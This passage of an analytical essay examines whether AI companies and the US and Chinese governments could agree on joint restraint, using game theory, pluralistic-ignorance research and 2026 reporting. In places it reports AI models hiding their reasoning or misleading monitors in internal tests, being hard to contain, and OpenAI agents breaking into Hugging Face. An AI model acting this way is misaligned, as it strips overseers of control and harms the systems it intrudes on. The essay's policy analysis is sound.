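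The Soviet biological weapons programme is the opposite case. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the convention banning them. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American officials rightly suspected a violation, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. A defector described the programme to British intelligence in 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

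Even here, the Soviets may have misread American motives. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed the same, they were mistaken, although the Americans were right to suspect them. But this belief was also a convenient excuse, and it is hard to tell how many of those involved sincerely held it.

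Governments have also trusted too much. In 1935, Britain agreed with Adolf Hitler that the German fleet would stay at 35 percent of the size of the British fleet. Baliga and Sjöström treat this as a case of a leader committed to an arms race pretending he wanted to avoid one. Jervis adds that British leaders' views about how the First World War began had made them too ready to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited. A leader who has learned about the security dilemma can therefore excuse a real aggressor.

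### The realist objection

Realists, who hold that states without a world government must look after themselves, conclude that nobody should rely on a rival's motives. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) describe prudent distrust as close to a golden rule of international relations. Any rival benefits if others hold back, so a dangerous one will sound just like a safe one. Motives can also change. As Jervis points out, leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors. The same is true in AI, where a board can replace a chief executive and voters can replace a government.

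The objection is right that motives are uncertain, but that doesn't make distrust the safe choice. Suppose x is 3 for A, so that its trust threshold is 50 percent, and B will in fact hold back with 80 percent probability. A would get 3.2 on average by holding back and 2.6 by racing. If A assumes the worst and races, it gives up 0.6 on average and gives B a reason to race next time. Assuming the worst is also a guess about motives, as the missile gap showed, and it can be just as wrong as a hopeful guess.

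The realist has a stronger reply when thresholds are high. In the example with five kinds of company, the outcome depended on whether 4 or 5 percent of companies would race regardless, and no intelligence agency could measure a rival's motives that precisely. A company that needs to be 96 percent sure of the other side would be reckless to rely only on its reading of that side's motives.

But actors can also reduce how much they lose if they are wrong. Jervis observes that a state which can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. The United States had given up biological weapons before the convention existed, but it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so the Soviet violation did not leave it defenceless. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb likewise argued that their country could let the Soviet Union gain a lead without being in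 danger, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

AI companies that are a few months apart have a smaller margin than the United States had then. This hardly matters for sharing test results, but it makes the realist objection much harder to answer for a halt in training, unless each company can find out that its rival has resumed while it still has time to catch up.

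## Private concern that others underestimate

According to the third premise, AI actors race partly because they underestimate how worried the others are. Social psychologists have studied a similar mistake, called pluralistic ignorance, in student clubs and in whole countries. It occurs when many people privately hold a view but most of them wrongly think that few others do. Although there are only six companies, they employ thousands of people and answer to legislators and voters, and members of any of these groups can misjudge one another's views. A chief executive who wrongly thinks that the staff want to press ahead has less reason to slow down, and so does a senator who wrongly thinks that voters don't care.

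### How a group misreads itself

Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport described the pattern in *Students' Attitudes* (1931), a study of Syracuse University. Many fraternity members there did not object to admitting minority students but thought the other members would.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller measured the same kind of mistake at Princeton in 1993. They asked 132 students to rate, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. The students put themselves at about 5 and the average student at about 7. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises the follow-ups. A second study, with 242 students, varied which question came first and found the same pattern. In another, 94 students gave their opinion of a ban on beer kegs. Those who felt that their views differed from their peers' were less inclined to act on their opinion and more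 alienated.

Such mistakes last because people mostly see each other's behaviour, which can hide what they think. A student who drinks at a party despite private unease looks just like one who enjoys it. She knows she is hiding her unease but assumes her friends' cheerfulness is real. When nobody objects, each of them takes the others' silence for agreement, and whoever speaks first risks being the only one to object. Similarly, a worried engineer who comes in every morning to train the next model looks confident to colleagues.

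The economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, his term for misstating one's wishes because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In his account, each person joins a protest once enough others have joined, but nobody can see how many would be enough for anyone else.

Suppose ten researchers at an AI company all privately want a pause. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak once two colleagues have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first speaks, and an outsider would conclude that the other nine are content. If the second researcher becomes slightly bolder and needs only one colleague to have spoken, all ten speak, though nobody's opinion of a pause has changed. The chain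 resembles the spread of fear in the arms race model, except that here each person who speaks makes it safer for the next to speak.

People may also overestimate how much speaking out would hurt them. Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, found that people expect worse social consequences from changing their political views than they would actually face. This is only partly reassuring for AI researchers, who can lose their salary as well as friends if they publicly criticise their employer.

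### Guesses about other people's willingness

The largest measurement of pluralistic ignorance concerns climate action. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether respondents would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country would do the same. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would give, but the average guess was that 43 percent would.

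A gap of that size can change decisions. Someone who would contribute only if at least half of the country did would refuse if they believed the guess of 43 percent, but agree if they knew the true figure was 69 percent. Some of the gap may arise because people tend to underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. But that tendency pulls guesses towards the middle of the scale, so it could lower 69 percent to 60 but could hardly lower it to 43, which is below the midpoint.

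*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) predicted people's guesses about their compatriots' willingness from facts about each country, and actual willingness was among the most important predictors. People thus seem to have some sense of how willing their compatriots are, even though they guess too low.

*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2019) used six surveys of ordinary people, political elites and intellectual elites to study what people in the United States and China thought others believed about the climate. Every group underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. Respondents' guesses also leaned towards their own opinions, so those who were worried about the climate guessed higher than those who weren't. When respondents learned that more people shared these views than they had thought, their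 own support for climate policy rose. This is a fairly close parallel to two countries misreading each other's concern about AI, though the surveys asked about populations, not governments.

An AI company also has to judge whether its rival would rather win than cooperate. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants, in which people overestimated how much others see one side's gain as the other side's loss. In the game between companies A and B, an executive who made this mistake would overestimate the rival's payoff from racing while the other company holds back (x). It is unknown whether executives make this mistake, and in some AI markets they would be right to think that rivals see a contest with one winner.

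### What a correction can do

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether correcting people's underestimates of how many others share a view changes their behaviour. They invited 500 young married men in Riyadh to sessions of about 30 men from the same neighbourhood. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only 63 percent of the others in their session agreed.

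The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. The wives' employment rates did not clearly differ between the two groups.

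This is good evidence that a mistaken belief about others can stop people from acting, but the husbands had an easier problem than AI companies have. A husband who feared his neighbours' disapproval only had to learn what they thought. A private message was enough because the neighbours didn't have to learn about him or do anything. A company also needs its rivals to hold back, so they have to learn about its concern too.

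Other corrections have achieved less. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* covers 3,653 adults in 11 countries, who again underestimated how many people shared their belief in climate change. Telling them the true share had little effect beyond making them slightly more willing to voice their own opinion. That small effect is still relevant to Kuran's researchers, for whom it was enough that one person became a little bolder.

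Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes an experiment led by Kevin Tiede. Participants who learned that only 4 percent of people had donated to climate action were no more willing to discuss the subject, sign petitions or donate than a control group. None of the experiment's three groups showed an obvious effect on real donations. Tiede concluded that telling people how many others support climate action is probably not enough.

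The 4 percent figure also raises doubt about whether the 69 percent who told Andre and colleagues they would give would do so. The two figures come from different requests, so they are not strictly comparable. But if few people pay when actually asked, the guess of 43 percent may have been too high for the share who would give, even though it was too low for the share who say they would. The same could be true of companies that say they are willing to slow down.

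Politicians also respond to corrections, at least in their attitudes. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports an experiment with 534 state legislators. The legislators became less supportive of undemocratic practices when researchers corrected their mistaken beliefs about the other party's voters.

### What surveys on AI have asked

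To find pluralistic ignorance about AI, researchers have to ask the same group how worried they are and how worried they think the others are. Most surveys cover only respondents' own views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts in this way, and *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) did the same with local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled an audience at Harvard and restates the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a September 2026 poll on a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also surveyed Americans in 2026.

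| Source | Group | Own view |
|---|---|---|
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | AI experts | 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | AI researchers in 2023 | Chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment: median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 people at the Harvard event | Mean estimate of existential risk: 50.5% before the event, 56.9% after |
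| Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely US voters | 68% for the bill, 25% against |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Employed Americans | 41% somewhat or very worried that AI will cost them their job or some of their hours |

These figures give some indirect support to the first premise, that enough AI actors share the concern, because voters and experts influence companies and governments. They don't support the third premise, because they don't measure what anyone believed about other people's views. For example, 63 percent of Republican voters supported the bill, but a Republican legislator might well assume that the party's voters oppose a pause. In 2012 and 2014, American state legislators greatly overestimated how conservative their voters were, but finding out whether legislators make this mistake about AI would require asking them.

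People could also overestimate others' concern. The Harvard audience's average estimate before the event was ten times the median AI researcher's, so anyone who assumed that researchers think like the people at such lectures would believe researchers are far more worried than they are.

One survey that asked both questions found a mistake in that direction. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend, to rate a series of statements, first for themselves and then as they thought their community would. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that their community did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety research and work on more capable AI as incompatible, but most colleagues did not. They accurately guessed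 which research directions their colleagues found promising.

These researchers discuss AI's dangers for a living, so their fears were hardly secret. They also volunteered through an online forum, before most of the events that now worry AI staff. The result is therefore weak evidence about sales staff or board members in 2026.

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each, all on general attitudes toward AI. Participants consistently underestimated how positively others felt about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it. This finding is compatible with the third premise, because a person can enjoy using today's AI and still fear future AI. But it is a reason not to assume that the views people keep to themselves about AI are always fearful.

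Nobody appears to have published both measurements for the staff of the leading companies, their executives or national legislators, so for these groups the third premise rests on an analogy with climate opinion. Researchers could replace the analogy fairly cheaply by asking employees, in an anonymous survey, whether they would support a slowdown that rival companies joined, and what share of their colleagues and of their rivals' staff they think would say yes.

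### What employees tell each other and reporters

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one colleague wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners.

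People in these circles already knew of one another's concern. If anyone underestimated it, it was more likely people outside the chats, such as other departments, executives or the public. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, an attentive outsider, took the number of signatures on a July letter from AI company employees as a sign that support for caution was stronger than expected.

The events after the resignation look a little like Kuran's chain. Common Dreams quotes several researchers who then backed Coxon openly. One of them, Anthropic's head of alignment research Evan Hubinger, considered the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Six people told The Irish Times that some workers had begun urging top executives to pause.

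But the workers may have become more worried as well as bolder. OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and employees at several companies had met to discuss it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* cites the commentator Andrew Curran, who said that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies began to shift in June, as tests showed the models becoming more capable and more persistent. In Kuran's example, by contrast, opinions stayed the same and only the willingness to voice them changed.

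*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, gave more detail, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

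In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Ya Libnan notes that Amodei later confirmed part of the account by writing that Anthropic had pushed back its schedule for releasing new models.

Two dozen sources can't show how common these fears are, because the most worried employees have the most reason to talk to a reporter. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii nevertheless described the alarm as nearly universal, according to IBTimes UK. He may be right, but he couldn't have known that from the article. Representative Greg Casar drew the more modest conclusion that Americans should hear from these employees directly.

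The article contains better evidence about what employees think of their leaders. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Yet the same executives were warning the public about those risks. If the employees are wrong, people can misread a leader's motives even from inside the company, and rivals with less information could easily do the same. If the employees are right, rivals have good reason to discount what the executives say.

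### Leaders who voice their concern and race anyway

Company heads have voiced their concern publicly. Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and his company went on building larger models. In November 2026, Ya Libnan reports, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said there was no way forward without regulation. If leaders still race after hearing each other's warnings for years, ignorance of each other's concern does not seem to be the reason.

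The Irish Times reports more ordinary reasons not to slow down. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public. The companies feared that agreeing to slow down would break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. They also risked losing ground to Chinese start-ups if they slowed down. All three reasons would remain even if every company's concern became common knowledge, because none of them depends on a mistake about what another company fears.

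Defenders of the premise can reply that a company may hear a rival's concern without believing that it will guide what the rival does. Suppose company A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that company B would join it in holding back. Suppose also that 95 percent of companies that would join A would publish warnings about AI, and that 80 percent of companies that would race regardless would do the same, because warnings please regulators and worried staff. B's warning should then raise A's estimate from 40 to only 44 percent. If A holds back only when its estimate is at least 50 percent, it still races. More warnings would hardly help, because a company with a reason to issue one warning has the same reason to repeat it.

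Even if A is sure that B's worry is real, it could misjudge how much B would give up to act on it. Altman told employees in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people at the meeting. That matched his public position, but many of the employees wanted a slowdown, and he could expect his words to leak. An Anthropic executive who read about the meeting would therefore have learned little about what OpenAI would do if it were ahead.

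The reply preserves the third premise by making it harder to test. A company that races because it doubts its rivals behaves like one that would race whatever they did. Their behavior would differ only if the rivals verifiably held back, because the first company would then hold back too.

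## What US and Chinese leaders worry about, and where it overlaps

The heads of the big American AI companies have heard one another describe similar dangers. The first premise, that enough AI actors hold the same safety concern, is harder to establish between governments. American and Chinese leaders now both say that humans must keep control of AI, but they may mean different things by it. Even if they mean the same thing, they may want to respond differently.

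### What two governments can share

| What they share | Example | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Both call for "control" of AI | What they mean by it |
| A concern | Both fear that an AI system will escape its operators | How much this matters to them compared with other dangers |
| A ranking | Both fear this more than falling behind the other | How soon they expect it |
| A timetable | Both expect it within a few years | Which measures would leave them better off |
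| An interest | Both would be better off if both adopted a certain measure | Whether each trusts the other to keep to it |

US and Chinese leaders can use the same words about AI without sharing the same concerns. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be controllable, but Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments from July 2026, that this can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Sometimes it is not clear that the two governments even use the same word. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI in its account of the same meeting, quoted in The Straits Times' *What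 to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Evidence that two governments share a concern doesn't establish the second premise, that each actor prefers joint restraint. If both fear the same weapon, each may decide that it has to build it first. Governments can also have a common interest in a measure without sharing the concern behind it. One might want labels on AI-generated video to stop fraud, and the other to protect its leaders from fakes, and both could gain from a common standard.

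### What the two countries have put in writing

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people. This was a sensible choice, since diplomats have reason to sound agreeable abroad.

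The researchers went through each document line by line and recorded 430 quotations, labelling each by the risk or the method of governing AI it discussed. Two of them then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

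| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
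| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two risks with strong overlap are ordinary product safety concerns, which a government could have without worrying about catastrophe. The dangers that might justify a slowdown fall under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap is only moderate and varies widely between dangers.

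The study also compares, to some extent, what Chinese companies wrote with what a former American government wrote. Companies wrote the documents behind 48 percent of the Chinese quotations but only 12 percent of the American ones. The US executive branch supplied 85 percent of the American quotations, many of them from an executive order by Joe Biden that Donald Trump has since rescinded. The study also measures agreement about what the risks are, but not how each country ranks them or how soon it expects them.

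*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) is an older, more alarming collection of public statements by officials, scientists and executives. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Four American senators warned that AI could one day help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

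Wasil and Durgin searched for terms such as "existential risk" and looked for statements that acknowledged extreme danger, so their collection shows that people in both countries had such worries but not how common they were. The Chinese warnings came mostly from professors, while several of the American ones came from members of Congress. The best official Chinese example comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which told companies in one standard to be cautious with models able to deceive humans or copy themselves. The standard also listed content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system among the main security risks.

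### Loss of control

Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about systems that copy themselves or evade oversight, but much more discussion of such systems in the United States. Chinese officials have since become more explicit. On 15 September 2025, TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks more finely and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that the new version also added a principle on preventing loss of control. A commentator on the website of China's internet regulator wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

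In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the framework as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They add that the Communist Party remains as focused on information content as before. The framework is not binding, so it is better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about than of what companies must do.

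Xi Jinping himself discussed AI risk at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Risk was one of the four main points of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and later for constant improvement of measures against loss of control. Arcesati knows of no earlier time when Xi used the phrase "loss of control" specifically about AI.

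She doubts, however, that he meant, as Western safety researchers do, that an AI system might pursue aims its builders never intended. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had written of human control in a wider sense that included preserving human judgement. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches and now give it a prominent place. She can't tell whether this is a lasting strategy or opportunism, since a country that wants to lead global AI governance has to address other countries' fears.

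In the same paragraph of the speech where he called for protection from runaway AI, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but he probably had in mind US limits on chip sales to China, which the United States justifies on national security grounds.

American officials have also acknowledged the danger, but several have said that it isn't their main worry. In early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that building, rather than "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on AI talks with China, told an audience in New York in June 2026 that China overtaking the United States was the biggest risk of AI, ahead of safety or job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September,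 he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Trump has urged caution about AI but resists regulating it. In September, he told reporters he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that he also promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

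Joint restraint is harder if the United States fears a Chinese lead more than losing control of AI, even if its fear of losing control is sincere. Suppose it values joint restraint at 4, racing while China holds back at 2, joint racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. It should then hold back if it sees at least a 1/3 chance that China will too. But if it regards falling behind as a disaster and values holding back alone at −3, it needs a 2/3 chance. Learning that Xi also fears runaway AI would help only if it raised the American estimate to that level.

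People who have discussed the subject with Chinese counterparts are more hopeful. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, say they went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to make the American case about loss of control. They talked to researchers, officials and company representatives, and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. But they already advocated it when they went, and their account leaves out what the Chinese officials told them.

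### Cyberattack

Both governments have become more worried about AI-led cyberattacks, and the evidence that they share this concern is strong. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that the order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing.

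Alarm in China grew after Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. The head of China's main security agency issued a rare warning that adversaries could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, citing recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) adds that an American security company had used AI to build an experimental tool for taking over accounts on WeChat, a messaging service with 1.4 billion monthly users. The company didn't release the tool, but it drew attention in China.

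Yet each government mainly fears the other's models. Bessent said in November that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) lists steps on each side against the other's products: China's vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude, and American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

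If both sides defend themselves by getting ahead, their shared fear of cyberattack gives them a reason to race. They have a common interest only where the attacker is a third party, such as a criminal group, or where nobody intended the attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders from any government. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain them.

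### Biological misuse

If terrorists used AI to make a virus, it might spread to both countries, and neither government would gain. According to GCSP, Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The chair's statement at the Shanghai conference in July called for more cooperation to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks from abusing AI.

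Chinese regulators came to the biological danger late and have been less consistent about it. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 version of a TC260 standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the committee removed the reference from a later draft. When a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, it classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order instead focused on how much easier AI makes it to develop such a weapon than it would be with the internet alone. According to Longterm Wiki, Framework 2.0 lists the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the US and Chinese lists of dangers have since become more alike.

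A company can refuse to serve a terrorist if its model stays on its own servers, but it can't take back a model that a terrorist has downloaded. China's leading companies publish many of their models, and Xi encouraged open source in the same speech in which he warned of misuse. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that open models give China a rare chance to make the world depend on its technology. To keep the most capable models from people who would misuse them, China would therefore have to give up more than the United States, where the leading companies already sell access to their models instead of publishing them.

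### Nuclear command

In 2024, the US and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares this with the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, which affirmed human control of AI in general. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had extended the idea to all major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's summary of Xi's words, which is vaguer and mentions only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

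Of the five dangers, this is the one where concern and interest match best. A false warning that set off a nuclear exchange would be a disaster for both countries, whichever had the better AI. Each country also gains from keeping humans in charge of its own weapons whatever the other does, so in the terms of the earlier game it hardly needs to trust its rival. This agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether the two could slow down AI development together, where holding back alone puts a country at a disadvantage.

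### Social and political stability

The Chinese government has acted most firmly on dangers that hardly appear in American policy. Chan lists deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give politically unacceptable answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, psychological dependence on chatbots, and a mass movement strong enough to topple the Communist Party. In China, developers must register most new public-facing models and put them through a series of tests before release. China also has extensive rules on labelling AI-generated content and on how humanlike a chatbot may be.

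Some of this overlaps with American worries, but much of it doesn't. Both countries want to protect children, and Xiao thinks this subject, along with jobs and education, may be politically the easiest place to start. But an American official who objects to censorship could see a chatbot that avoids discussing Tiananmen Square as one of the dangers of Chinese AI, while a Chinese official would consider it safe. If both governments called for protection against "manipulation by AI", they might mean entirely different things.

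### Do they already agree on the worst dangers?

The commentary republished by GCSP argues that the great powers, despite their rivalry, are coming to worry about the same four extreme risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion, and systems that their operators can't control. It also finds similar remedies. A South Korean law, a Chinese framework and an American draft bill all single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations or more. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme dangers before release. Laws in California and New York require companies to report serious incidents, and Chinese frameworks also require rapid reporting.

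The commentary usefully corrects the idea that China doesn't take AI safety seriously, but its evidence about the US is weak. The bill was a discussion draft, the laws belong to two states, and the president, who would have to make an agreement, opposes compulsory rules. The commentary also introduces the four risks as undisputed, then concedes that the fourth, loss of control, is the most debated. Siddiqui and colleagues had found little recognition in China that the third, persuasion, is a dangerous capability.

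Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, takes the opposite view, arguing that AI safety experts too often assume China shares American fears. He finds no Chinese political leaders or company founders warning, as Altman did in 2015, that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The statements in Wasil and Durgin's collection don't refute him, because the Chinese people who gave such warnings were mostly scientists.

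Chan explains the difference mainly by timing. American companies are trying to get AI systems to develop better AI systems, and their leaders think the point at which this process runs away may be close. Chinese companies are working on the same thing. But they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe that point is still a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. Chan therefore sees little reason for China to accept a slowdown when its companies want to go faster to catch up.

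A disagreement about timing alone can have this effect, even if the two countries agree completely about how bad a disaster would be. Suppose the payoffs are still 4 for joint restraint, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone, but racing past a restrained rival is worth 5 if AI stays under control for the length of the agreement and −5 if it doesn't. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of losing control in that time values racing past a restrained rival at 2, so it prefers joint restraint. A government that sees a 5 percent chance values it at 4.5, more than joint restraint, so it races whatever it believes about the other. Trusting its rival to hold back could change its decision only if it put the chance above 10 percent. The two governments could therefore have common knowledge that they both fear runaway AI and still fail to agree on restraint, because they disagree about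 how likely it is during the agreement.

If Chan is right that a shortage of computing power makes the danger look distant to Beijing, then American limits on chip sales, which the Commerce Department tightened again in November 2026, help keep it looking distant. Yet Bessent believes China is willing to discuss AI only because the United States is ahead, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead makes him more willing to allow talks. The American lead may therefore make talks more likely while making China less worried about the danger.

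Chan himself sees some change, mentioning that a senior official at China's internet regulator recently warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American breakouts. Xiao adds that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai have recently talked publicly about AGI and the need for safety evaluation. Lu thinks Chinese leaders saw the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and take it more seriously now that their models are close to the frontier. That fits Chan's account of the past but suggests the difference he describes may not last.

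The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because GCSP's evidence is about which dangers each country lists, while Chan's is about how highly each country ranks them and how soon they might arrive. China can list runaway AI as a danger and still see no reason to slow down this year. But Chan is too pessimistic when he says that cooperation will be impossible until Americans understand China's worries. The two countries reached their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons without first agreeing about AI in general.

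### Different reasons for the same measure

Governments can support the same measure for different reasons, as long as each expects to be better off with it. The comparison below applies this to five measures.

| Measure | Main American reason | Main Chinese reason | Where interests diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Cyberattack | Forbidden content, and increasingly cyberattack | What to test for |
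| Labels on AI-generated content | Fraud and deepfakes | Deepfakes of leaders and social unrest | Who can trace the content, and why |
| Protection against theft of models | Copying by rivals and criminals | Leaks of Chinese technology | Each suspects the other of stealing |
| Alerts about incidents | An accident that looks like an attack | The same | How much an alert reveals |
| Joint slowdown | Loss of control, perhaps soon | Loss of control, probably later | Who is ahead when it starts |

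The United States and China could both sign a rule that companies must test their models before release without changing anything, because each could comply by running the tests it already had. A Chinese test for whether a model produces forbidden text about chemicals may pass a model that refuses to answer, while an American test of how much the model would help someone build a weapon also has to cover what it can do once a user gets around the refusal. A joint rule would reduce the danger that worries the United States only if it required the second kind of test. China would have little reason to object to that requirement if it also feared such weapons, but it might object if the tests gave Americans a close look at its best models.

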